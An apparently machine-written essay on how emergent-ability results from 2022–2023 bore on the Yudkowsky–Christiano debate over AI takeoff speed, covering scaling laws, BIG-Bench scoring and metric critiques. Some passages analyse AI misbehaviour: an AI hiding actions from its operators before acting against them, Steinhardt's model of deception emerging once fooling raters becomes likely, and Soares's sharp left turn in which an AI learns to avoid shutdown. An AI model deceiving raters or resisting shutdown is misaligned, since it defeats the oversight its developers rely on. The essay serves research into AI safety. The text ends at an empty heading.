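# How emergent-ability findings were used on both sides of the 2022–2024 takeoff debate

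## The dispute over sudden or gradual AI progress

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and the people who expect one disagree about how long it will last and how smooth progress will be. Discontinuity proponents expect capability to arrive in large jumps, with little usable warning. Continuity proponents expect each system to follow a slightly weaker one, so that people can track progress even if it is fast.

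The two camps argued mainly from historical analogy until 2022, when several groups of researchers reported that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, gain some abilities suddenly as developers make them bigger. Discontinuity proponents cited those findings. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the models' answers, and continuity proponents cited their argument. How much either result could settle the dispute depends on what the camps disagreed about beforehand.

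### Christiano's forecast and Yudkowsky's reply

The fullest record of the disagreement is the transcript of a September 2021 chat-channel debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. MIRI (2021) posted the transcript on 22 November. Yudkowsky argued that AI progress would be sudden.

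Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their discussion on a forecast from Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano predicted that world output, the total value of goods and services produced, would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts for the forecast to have content, because a growing economy that doubles in one year has also more than doubled over the four years ending at the same moment. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of a little under 3 percent a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19 percent a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100 percent. Christiano called his forecast a slow takeoff, a slightly misleading name, since growth would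 be several times faster than today's.

He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would change the world almost as much. The second claim relies heavily on investors' incentives. If an investor can fund a system powerful enough to take over the world, then six months earlier, half the money should have been enough to build one that could only transform it, and six months of enormous profits would have justified the investment.

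Yudkowsky mostly agreed that if you look hard enough for a precursor, you will nearly always find one. But he denied that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology has anything like 95 percent of the effect, or even 10 percent. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, added only a few new techniques to existing ones and still broke the trend in Go performance. Feedback can also turn a tiny technical difference into a huge practical one, and his example was a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the population shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its starting size after 10,000 generations, but at 1.001 times, it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought AI systems able to improve themselves would cross a threshold of this kind.

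He also thought world output was the wrong thing to forecast. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day does little for the economy if approval takes most of the time, and he expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back nearly everything that weaker AI could do. A system that could hide most, but not all, of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait before acting against them. So growth might stay near 5 percent a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore human institutions killed everyone. Even if that scenario is wrong, this is a good objection to using world output to gauge AI capability. Christiano's forecast could fail even if the technology improved quite smoothly, because the economy might not have absorbed the intermediate systems.

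Yudkowsky and Christiano argued longest over the analogy to human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky inferred that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities at once. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so large, easy gains in those abilities lay unused. AI developers, he argued, select for usefulness all the time and would pick up such gains as soon as they became available. Yudkowsky replied that a design with that kind of generality evidently exists, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that someone could come across it before weaker systems had transformed the economy. Alexander came to think that the chimpanzee case deserved little weight as evidence. That seems largely right, because a single transition, under a selection process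 quite unlike engineering, shows that a broad jump is possible but is weak evidence of how likely one is.

A week later Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecasting researcher, joined the conversation, and the disagreement narrowed. As Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky described it, Yudkowsky saw advanced AI as an innovation, like the first aeroplane, while Christiano saw it as an industry, like semiconductors. Christiano accepted that innovations bring sudden jumps in progress. He first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about six years ahead of the earlier trend in Go, then revised this to probably ten. But few people had spent much on Go programs before DeepMind did, and he expected jumps to become rare once an industry was spending billions on every available improvement.

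Cotra also pointed out that the two men might not differ much on how long the final stage would take. Yudkowsky thought the step from subhuman to superhuman AI could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano expected roughly the latter. Christiano ruled out two hours because he thought an AI able to make the step in two years would have appeared years earlier. They therefore disagreed about what would come before the final stage. Christiano was the less confident of the two, and according to Alexander he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

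### What depends on the answer

If a takeoff is gradual, people will see it begin. Researchers can test alignment methods on systems slightly below human level and fix what fails, and governments have time to react. If it is sudden, researchers must have the methods ready beforehand, without trial and error on comparable systems. The AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates this with jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Today a developer can patch a jailbreak in the next version. In a fast takeoff, developers might have to prevent every jailbreak before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely.

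Testing on weaker systems also works only if they have the same faults as stronger ones, which gradual progress doesn't guarantee. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) warned that experiments on small models may misrepresent the harms of large ones. Similarly, if regulators can extrapolate from existing models, they can write requirements before a dangerous ability appears. Otherwise, they have to examine each new model after training, or restrict models by size without knowing which size is dangerous.

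Gradual progress does not guarantee a good outcome either. Alexander expected a gradual takeoff to involve messy competition among companies and governments, with nobody in control of the result. Yudkowsky doubted that warning would lead to much action, citing rich countries' failure to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic once they had supplies for themselves.

### Measuring a language model

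Of the arguments so far, only those about Go involve measurements of an AI system's abilities. The experiments that entered the debate in 2022 also measured such abilities, and they rely on a small set of terms.

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Developers train a model by running it on a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). "Scale" can refer to the number of parameters or to training compute, and developers usually increase both together.

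Per-token loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 for a certain and correct prediction, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 2.3 for a probability of one tenth. Training lowers the average loss over a large body of text. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts about as well as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

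A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this average loss from scale. In its simplest form, with C for training compute, it is a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. On logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −α. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent, and a thousand times would cut it by about 29 percent. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, because the loss falls predictably when all three grow together, and too little of one limits the gain from the others. The fit holds across several orders of magnitude, but it can't hold forever, because some of human text is unpredictable to any model.

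A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. MMLU, a widely used one, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing earns about 25 percent. A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Exact match, for example, gives credit only if the whole answer is right, while a more lenient metric might give most of the credit for a sum with one wrong digit.

Readers of the 2021 debate were already arguing over how loss relates to abilities. In the comments under the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Matthew Barnett, who wrote AI questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, plotted the perplexity of successive models on a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend, so he concluded that it had been fairly predictable. The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that the trend line did not show what a model could do, and that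 no one had used it to forecast which ability would appear next or the scale at which models would start to learn a task from a few examples. Barnett answered that he would be surprised if many task scores moved very differently from perplexity, though he allowed that arithmetic might be an exception.

Both sides made valid points, partly about different questions. Even an excellent forecast of average loss can leave it unclear when a particular ability will appear. But the lack of a published forecast for an ability in 2018 doesn't show that nobody could have made one, and Barnett complained that hardly anyone had tried.

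### Four separate questions

The word "sudden" covers at least four claims about a gain in ability, and the takeoff debate often ran them together.

1. Is the gain sharp when plotted against scale? A gain is sharp if the score rises from near chance to high over a narrow range of parameters or training compute. Researchers usually plot scale logarithmically, so a line that looks almost vertical may still cover a several-fold increase in compute. The spacing of the models matters too. If each one is ten times the size of the last, nobody can locate the rise more precisely than that.

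2. Could anyone have predicted it from smaller models? The test is whether a forecast made before the larger model existed would have come close to its score. An explanation found afterwards is much weaker evidence, because there are many quantities to search through and one of them is likely to look smooth.

3. Does it affect one test or many abilities at once? Yudkowsky's chimpanzee argument needs a broad jump, in which a single change improves performance across unrelated fields. A leap in three-digit addition is a different sort of event. The safety plan from the company Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that there will be no large jumps in general capability, and for evidence from recent AI it looks to sufficiently broad benchmarks.

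4. Is it fast in calendar time? A plot against scale has no dates on it. The same Google DeepMind plan assumes that progress is roughly continuous relative to computing power, research effort and data, and explicitly not relative to time. If AI systems take over much of the research, the effort itself accelerates, and progress could be smooth by this definition while still going very fast by the calendar.

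An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose a laboratory trains four models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before, and tests them on translation from a rarely written language. They score 2, 3, 4 and 71 percent. The laboratory had seen a similar jump at a per-token loss of about 2.0 in an earlier series of models, tested on a different rare language. Its scaling law predicted that the fourth model would reach that loss, so the staff wrote down a forecast of 60 to 80 percent before training began. On each of forty other tests, the fourth model beats the third by a few points, about as much as the third beat the second. The laboratory took three years to find the money and chips for the fourth model.

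This gain was sharp and the laboratory predicted it, but it was confined to one ability and arrived slowly. A discontinuity proponent could truthfully cite the leap from 4 to 71 percent, and a continuity proponent the forecast, but neither would be claiming anything about a broad jump in capability. If the laboratory had obtained the extra computing power in two months instead of three years, the plot against scale would look the same, and only the answer to the fourth question would change.

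## The 2022 findings: smooth training loss, sudden task scores

Most of the measurements that entered the takeoff debate come from three 2022 publications. Ganguli and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published the first in February. In June, several hundred researchers released BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 test tasks for language models. The same month, Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent ability" in *Emergent abilities of large language models*, and most later work uses their definition. All three groups compared models of different sizes and found tasks on which small models scored at or near chance while the largest did much better.

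### Smooth averages and abrupt exceptions

Lower average loss tends to accompany better scores across a broad range of tasks. But Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that scores on a single task can follow a quite different pattern, citing three examples from other groups' published results.

GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher language models scored under 30 percent on MMLU, little better than guessing, at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60 percent at 280 billion. GPT-3 made a similar but smaller leap on the same test. For a set of Google models that write short computer programs, the share of programs that solved the problem rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very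 small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude of model size.

These cases are weaker evidence of sharpness than they look. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, but none between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise in addition accuracy happened somewhere within a thirteen-fold range. Gopher's gap is wider, since the next model down had 7 billion parameters and used about 1/43 of the training compute. Scores might have jumped at one point in that gap or climbed steadily across it. Google's program-writing models were closer together in size, but their scores reached only 13 percent and doubled when model size doubled, which isn't a very sharp rise.

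A task score can jump while the average loss falls smoothly because any one task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts. Suppose three-digit sums account for one token in every million of the training text. If the loss on those tokens fell from 3 to 0.5, the probability of the right token would rise from about 5 percent to about 61 percent, but the average loss would drop by only 0.0000025, far too little to see on a plot. Ganguli and colleagues compared this with the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than individual days. The comparison shows how a smooth average can coexist with abrupt exceptions, but it doesn't explain why a particular score jumps. They wrote that it was unclear when or why this happens.

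Some of the surprises described in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" involved no jump. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked which defendants would reoffend. They chose this task partly because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. Accuracy rose with size to 63 percent at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66 percent of COMPAS, a dedicated risk-scoring program. Bias rose smoothly too. When the description included race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending about 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones. Nobody had designed the models to do any of this. A developer could miss an ability of this kind, even if it improved smoothly with size, because no one had thought to test for it.

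Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that abrupt gains occurred on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare. They asked for a systematic count and for research into whether there are warning signs before a jump.

### How BIG-Bench scored breakthroughs

BIG-Bench made such a count possible. *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, a 2024 work by one of the benchmark's co-authors, reports that 450 people from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks they believed to be beyond the language models of the time. The tasks covered subjects from linguistics to mathematics and common sense, and the contributors ran them on models with millions to hundreds of billions of parameters.

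To find sudden gains without judging every plot by eye, the contributors defined a score for "breakthroughness". Arrange the models from smallest to largest and let yᵢ be the result of the i-th model. The score, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) restate it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, is:

B = ± (max y − min y) / √median[(yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)²]

The sign is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst one. The top of the fraction is the total gain, and the bottom is roughly the size of a typical step from one model to the next. If most steps are tiny and one is huge, the huge one has little effect on the median, so B is large. A companion score, "linearity", uses the mean instead of the median, so a single huge step lowers it.

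In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) work through an example with four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. Dividing the total gain of 85 points by the median step of 10 gives a B of 8.5. If the scores had climbed from 5 to 90 percent in equal steps, B would be 3. But B doesn't depend on the absolute size of the gain. Scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.2 and 30.0 percent give a B of 50, nearly six times as high as in the first example, though few people would call a 5-point gain a breakthrough. A high B is therefore mainly a reason to look at the plot.

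Tasks with high breakthroughness included figure-of-speech detection, questions about the periodic table and a modified form of arithmetic. Tasks that relied on knowledge or memorisation generally improved gradually. Breakthroughs were more common on tasks with several steps and on those with what *Artificial Scientific Discovery* calls brittle metrics, where a small difference in the answer greatly changes the score.

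The BIG-Bench contributors also noticed that many of the breakthroughs depended on how they scored the answers. The curve was often smooth when they gave partial credit or measured the log-probability a model assigned to the right answer. For example, if a model raises the probability of the right option on a multiple-choice question from 10 to 30 percent while a wrong option stays at 35, it still gets no credit. It gets full credit once the right option passes 35 percent. They published this observation almost a year before Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made it the centre of their critique.

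### Wei and colleagues' definition and catalogue

Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay close to random up to a certain scale and then climb well above random. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the subject with this definition, although it also mentions the dispute over metrics.

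The claim about prediction covers only extrapolation from smaller models' scores. If those models all score at chance, extending the line will predict chance for the next model too. A forecast could still be made from another quantity, such as the loss on the same task, which may have been changing all along. The definition also doesn't limit the gap in scale between neighbouring models.

Wei and colleagues' main figure has eight panels, each plotting scores against training compute on a logarithmic scale. The tasks include unscrambling words, writing words in the phonetic alphabet, and MMLU. The models received a few solved examples in the prompt and no further training, a method called few-shot prompting. The paper also lists the scale at which each ability appeared, and the table gives some of those entries. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite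 common misconceptions.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Mathematical word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
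| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The highest threshold in this selection is about 28,000 times the lowest, so language models did not become capable at a single scale. Each threshold is the size of the first model that did better than chance, and that model may still have been far from mastering the task. GPT-3 reached the threshold for three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, but at that size it still got 92 percent of the sums wrong.

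Wei and colleagues then sorted the 210 tasks in their copy of BIG-Bench by hand. Two of the co-authors did this together, since the definition leaves open what counts as "near random". They put 67 tasks, about a third, in the emergent group, which is consistent with the earlier impression at Anthropic. GPT-3 or LaMDA had been the first to beat chance on 25 of these, and PaLM on the other 42. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly with scale, and on 45 no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, in some cases because the results were too noisy or because larger models did worse. The sorting didn't always agree with BIG-Bench's formula. For example, they listed the periodic-table task as smooth, while the benchmark gives it as an example of a breakthrough.

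"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" found no clear pattern in the kinds of task that were emergent. Analogical reasoning and social reasoning had high shares of emergent tasks, but logical reasoning did not. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, even though it had supplied some of the earliest examples. This makes it harder to forecast the next jump from the nature of the task.

The MMLU result looks most like a broad jump. The benchmark's 57 subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social science, science and mathematics, and miscellaneous. Gopher and Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, both scored around chance in all four groups at 7 billion parameters. The largest models in the two families did far better, especially in the humanities and social science. But every MMLU question has the same format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes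 the jump to the point at which a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions properly, which would mean that scores can jump across many subjects without a similar jump in knowledge. A model that knows some history but cannot connect its answer to the letter B will score 25 percent in history, and in the other 56 subjects for the same reason. Once it learns the format, its scores rise in all the subjects together, as far as its existing knowledge allows.

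### Word in Context

The Word in Context test shows how a failure at one scale can mislead people about the next. Each question gives the model two sentences that contain the same word and tests whether it can tell if the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than that, even at 175 billion parameters. With several examples it reached about 55 percent on one set of questions, but Wei and colleagues noted that this small advantage did not seem to come from scale and disappeared on the official test set.

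GPT-3's developers suspected that it did poorly at comparing two sentences because it processes text only from left to right, and they suggested that a model that works in both directions might do better. PaLM also processes text from left to right. Its 62-billion-parameter version had not solved the problem either, but its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with nearly nine times the compute, scored clearly above chance.

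Discontinuity proponents could reasonably conclude from this that flat scores are poor evidence of a permanent limit, even when experts have a plausible explanation for them. The result is less useful as evidence about how quickly or broadly capabilities improve, because PaLM succeeded on one narrow test and required about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3.

### Techniques that help only large models

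Wei and colleagues also applied the idea of emergence to techniques, calling a technique emergent if it improved large models but had no effect on small ones or made them worse. Their best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples in the prompt include intermediate reasoning and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. On mathematical word problems, chain-of-thought prompting began to help LaMDA at about 68 billion parameters, while smaller versions did better when asked for the answer directly.

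This creates a testing problem that has little to do with the shape of any curve. Researchers who try a technique on small models may conclude that it is useless. If they then test a large model without it, they will underestimate what the model can do, and the ability may show up only when somebody tries the technique months after training. Anyone following the scores would then see a sudden improvement, even though the model's scale had not changed.

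The model size needed for a technique to work can also fall quickly. Google researchers initially found that instruction tuning, further training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models.

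### Doubts that the researchers raised themselves

Wei and colleagues thought emergence depended on more than model size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, PaLM scored above chance at 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not, even though PaLM 62B had used less training compute than either. The researchers suggested that better training data and differences in architecture might be responsible. PaLM 62B was also trained on more text than GPT-3, 780 billion tokens compared with 300 billion.

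Both sides of the debate can use these results. The thresholds in the table clearly apply only to particular models, and a regulator who took one of them as a safe limit on size could be wrong within a year. But the 14 tasks were varied, including logic puzzles, metaphors, reading comprehension and guessing films from emoji, and a change of recipe improved performance on all of them with no increase in compute. That is a little closer to Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example than any graph of performance against scale. It is weak evidence, though, because beating chance on a test is a low bar and the recipe differed in several ways at once.

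Wei and colleagues also plotted MMLU scores against perplexity on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, a measure much like the one Barnett used in the 2021 exchange. The curves resembled those for training compute, because perplexity and compute had moved together in the models they studied. They thought the two might not keep moving together as model designs changed, and that emergence was best seen as depending on many correlated variables.

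"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also considered whether its metrics were hiding steady improvement. Exact match can do this, as the 2023 critique later showed algebraically. The paper compared LaMDA's scores on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks with its loss on the correct answers. The loss fell on all six tasks, even among small models whose scores stayed at chance, so those models were improving in ways the scores did not show.

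Wei and colleagues concluded that their analysis offered no straightforward way to predict emergence. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss itself began to fall faster at about the model size where the score jumped. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options changed together across the smaller models and separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes a similar pattern on six independently chosen breakthrough tasks. There, accuracy rose sharply once a model's perplexity on general text fell below 8, and in the two largest models the gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. The loss on the right answer can therefore improve smoothly for a long time without showing when the model will start to give that answer a higher probability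 than the wrong ones.

Partial credit did not always remove the jump. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" rescored three written-answer tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench provided, and the sudden rise appeared each time. The paper concluded that exact match was not a complete explanation. That seems fair, but the test was not very demanding. Several of these metrics give credit for matching words or runs of words, which is still much coarser than measuring the probability of the right answer. Together with the smoother curves that the BIG-Bench contributors had found, the results suggest that some jumps depended heavily on the metric, and that nobody in 2022 knew how many.

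### From "implies" to "raises the question"

The abstract of *Emergent abilities of large language models* became more cautious between versions. In the first version, from June 2022, the existence of emergence "implies" that more scaling could give language models further capabilities. In the final version, it only "raises the question" of whether more scaling could do so. On Google's page for the paper, it "suggests" this. The final wording is the easiest to defend. Some abilities had appeared at large scale, which is a reason to expect more, but the catalogue also contained 45 tasks on which scaling had not yet helped. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that hardware might limit further growth, that some abilities might never emerge, and that others might emerge but level off well short of what people wanted. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a summary by Wei and Bommasani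 for general readers, also ended with a list of open questions.

Neither they nor Ganguli and colleagues made any claim about takeoff. Both groups warned that harmful abilities might appear in larger models without having shown up in smaller ones, but they didn't discuss how long it would take to get from human-level to far superhuman AI, or whether one system would suddenly pull ahead of the rest. BIG-Bench was also meant to measure what language models could do and extrapolate to larger ones, not to forecast takeoff.

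Readers quickly connected the paper to the takeoff debate. The pseudonymous writer aog posted the first version of the abstract on LessWrong and listed the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano as related reading. aog had previously argued against the idea that AI would cross a threshold of general intelligence and take off abruptly. aog wrote that the new paper did not resolve the debate but was strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps.

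## How the findings were used to argue for sudden jumps, 2022 to early 2023

aog was not the first to connect results of this kind with the future of AI. In October 2021, four months before Ganguli and colleagues published, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*. In January 2022 he expanded the argument in a series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*. OpenAI had published GPT-3's arithmetic scores in 2020, so he could draw on some of the same evidence.

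### Steinhardt's case against pure extrapolation

The series takes its name from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt calls any qualitative change that comes from an increase in quantity "emergence", and keeps "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium goes through a phase transition because a little of it does nothing remarkable, but enough of it packed closely together sustains a nuclear reaction. Economic specialisation is emergent but gradual, because nearly everyone in a small population has to farm, and people move into other trades little by little as the population grows. Steinhardt's definition of emergence is broader than Wei and colleagues' later one, because an ability that improved steadily can still count as emergent.

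His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Machine learning has repeatedly changed in kind when researchers used more data, more computing power or longer training.
2. Changes of this sort are common in physics, biology and economics, so the ones in machine learning are probably not flukes.
3. Developers will keep increasing the scale of their systems.

He concluded that future systems will behave in ways that nobody could foresee by extending current trends.

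He gave four main cases for the first premise. Scientists had proposed statistical machine translation in 1949, but IBM built its first such model only in the late 1980s, as storage became affordable. Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods around 2015, once there was enough computing power to train them. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it to do this. The fourth case was "grokking", which other researchers had reported in 2021 in small networks trained on artificial mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, a network got all its training problems right and almost no new ones. Its accuracy on new problems suddenly began to rise at around 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect by a million steps.

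Steinhardt dated the four cases to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred that trends would break more and more often. This inference is the weakest part of his argument. He admitted that selection and recency had probably affected the list, though he offered to bet on more phase transitions. Someone compiling the list in 1996 might well have included small surprises from 1994 and 1995 that are now forgotten. The items also differ greatly in size. The first two were changes over years in the methods a whole field preferred, while grokking is a finding about toy problems.

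Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers relied about 95 percent on data and 5 percent on philosophy, by which he meant thought experiments and reasoning from first principles, and he advised something closer to an even split. One reader objected that all his evidence of phase transitions came from experiments rather than philosophy. The objection is fair, because evidence that trends break does not show that thought experiments predict better. But Steinhardt did not claim that thought experiments were superior, and he also thought experimental findings often generalise surprisingly far.

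In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, another post in the series, he applied the idea to deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training only because good behaviour serves some other goal. He usually started out sceptical of such thought experiments, but reflecting on emergence removed some of his scepticism. This is a reasonable use of the evidence, because if new kinds of behaviour have appeared with scale before, the absence of a behaviour today is a poor reason to rule it out. But past surprises make every strange failure somewhat more plausible, and don't favour deception over the others.

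Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, also relied on Steinhardt in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022). He divided the development of advanced AI into three phases and expected each to have emergent dynamics that the previous one lacked. He added that the phases have no sharp boundaries, so he was using emergence to argue for new problems rather than a sudden jump.

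In the October 2021 essay, Steinhardt also estimated that new AI abilities had taken six months to five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, whereas institutions often take years or decades to respond to a technology. If models became good at hacking, for example, criminals might use them before anyone had prepared. He thought the delay in responding would be worse for foundation models, which developers train once and then adapt to many uses, because a flaw in one is hard to remove after people have built on it.

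Steinhardt cited GPT-3's arithmetic, which emerged over a roughly 30-fold increase in model size, as a striking case of fast emergence. His conclusion about institutions doesn't depend on this example, because a regulator that needed five years to act would be too slow to respond even to an ability that improved steadily over two. An interval of six months to five years is also compatible with Christiano's forecast, in which weaker systems transform the economy over several years before stronger ones arrive. Steinhardt's argument gave good reason to expect surprises and prepare early, but very little to expect a takeoff lasting days.

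### How deception could appear at a threshold

By February 2023 Steinhardt could cite Wei and colleagues' catalogue. In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* he described emergent properties as "by nature discontinuous", a stronger claim than his earlier definition, which had allowed for gradual change. Yet he spent most of the post trying to predict them, and he proposed two rules for doing so. The first is that an ability current models lack is likely to appear later if it would lower their training loss. This fits arithmetic, because the training text contains sums. The second is that complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more data. This fits chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes small models perform worse and large ones perform better.

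These rules indicate what to watch for, but not the scale at which it will arrive. Steinhardt also fitted them to cases he already knew about, which is much easier than forecasting.

He then worked out how deception might appear suddenly. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7 and training rewards high ratings. A typical good answer earns 6, a deceptive answer that the raters don't catch earns 6.5, and one they do catch earns 1. If the model gets away with deception with probability p, deception pays when

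6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6

which requires p to be above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A model that would succeed 90 percent of the time would never try, and one that would succeed 92 percent of the time would always try. A small gain in skill would produce a complete change in behaviour.

Steinhardt pointed out that the real change would be smoother, because the chance of success differs from question to question. In an invented example, the model's chances are spread evenly over a 20-point range. If the range is 70 to 90 percent, the model never deceives anyone. At 75 to 95 percent, deception pays on about 20 percent of questions, and at 80 to 100 percent it pays on about 45 percent. The change is now gradual but still steep, because deception goes from never paying to paying on about 45 percent of questions while the average chance of success rises by only ten points.

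The calculation assumes that training makes the model respond precisely to its expected rating, which real training does only approximately. The example is still useful because the skill improves steadily while the behaviour does not. Raters who counted deceptive answers would see none until late, but researchers who told the model to deceive them and measured how often it succeeded could track its progress from the beginning.

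### The sharp left turn

The phrase most closely associated with sudden jumps, "sharp left turn", comes from Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, published in mid-2022, Soares predicted that some team would eventually build an AI that performs well far outside its training conditions. It would master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. Soares used the phrase for this transition, and expected existing alignment methods to fail as it happened.

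His central premise is that accurate thinking helps with almost any task, so many kinds of training push an AI towards the same general skills. Nothing comparable pushes its goals towards the ones its developers want, because an AI can think well in pursuit of nearly any goal. When its abilities begin to spread to new fields, its good behaviour therefore may not spread with them. Soares imagined a company that trains an AI to let operators remove it from video games. The training works in the games, but after the sharp left turn, the AI understands that being shut down would prevent it from reaching its goals, and it starts to avoid shutdown.

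Soares's main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and sexual desire, not a wish to spread their genes. Once people could reason about such things, they invented condoms. He also used evolution to argue that the change would be sudden. If you plot how fast or how high animals can travel, or how much they can carry, each trend bends sharply when humans arrive with their machines. He did not think the AI would have to improve its own design, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

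He cited no scaling laws or emergence results. He discussed only one finding about language models, that they answer moral questions about as well as other questions, and argued that nobody should find this reassuring. He wrote that a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might seeing AI pass certain capability levels without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify those levels in advance.

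*AGI Ruin*, the list of reasons to expect disaster that MIRI's Yudkowsky first published in June 2022, also cited neither the scaling laws nor the jumps on benchmarks. He based his point about fast capability gains on human history, in which contraception and most other advanced technology arrived in one burst, very late in the development of human intelligence. He also argued that general intelligence has a fairly simple core structure, and that this is why a brain shaped by life on the savannah could get people to the Moon. His evidence from AI came from systems such as AlphaZero, which surpassed accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself.

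Yudkowsky gave a reason for ignoring the emergent-ability findings. He criticised people for giving great weight to cases that do not involve an optimisation process producing a general intelligence, and little to human evolution, the one case that does. By that standard, a sudden improvement at three-digit addition is no more relevant than a smooth decline in training loss.

The case made by Soares and Yudkowsky depends mostly on whether training an AI resembles natural selection closely enough. Wei and colleagues' catalogue of jumps therefore did little to support their case, which would stand almost unchanged even if every jump were shown to be an illusion. The debate has continued over the evolution analogy. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review from January 2025, is largely about that analogy and about how far an AI learns on its own or under human supervision.

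### Capability overhang

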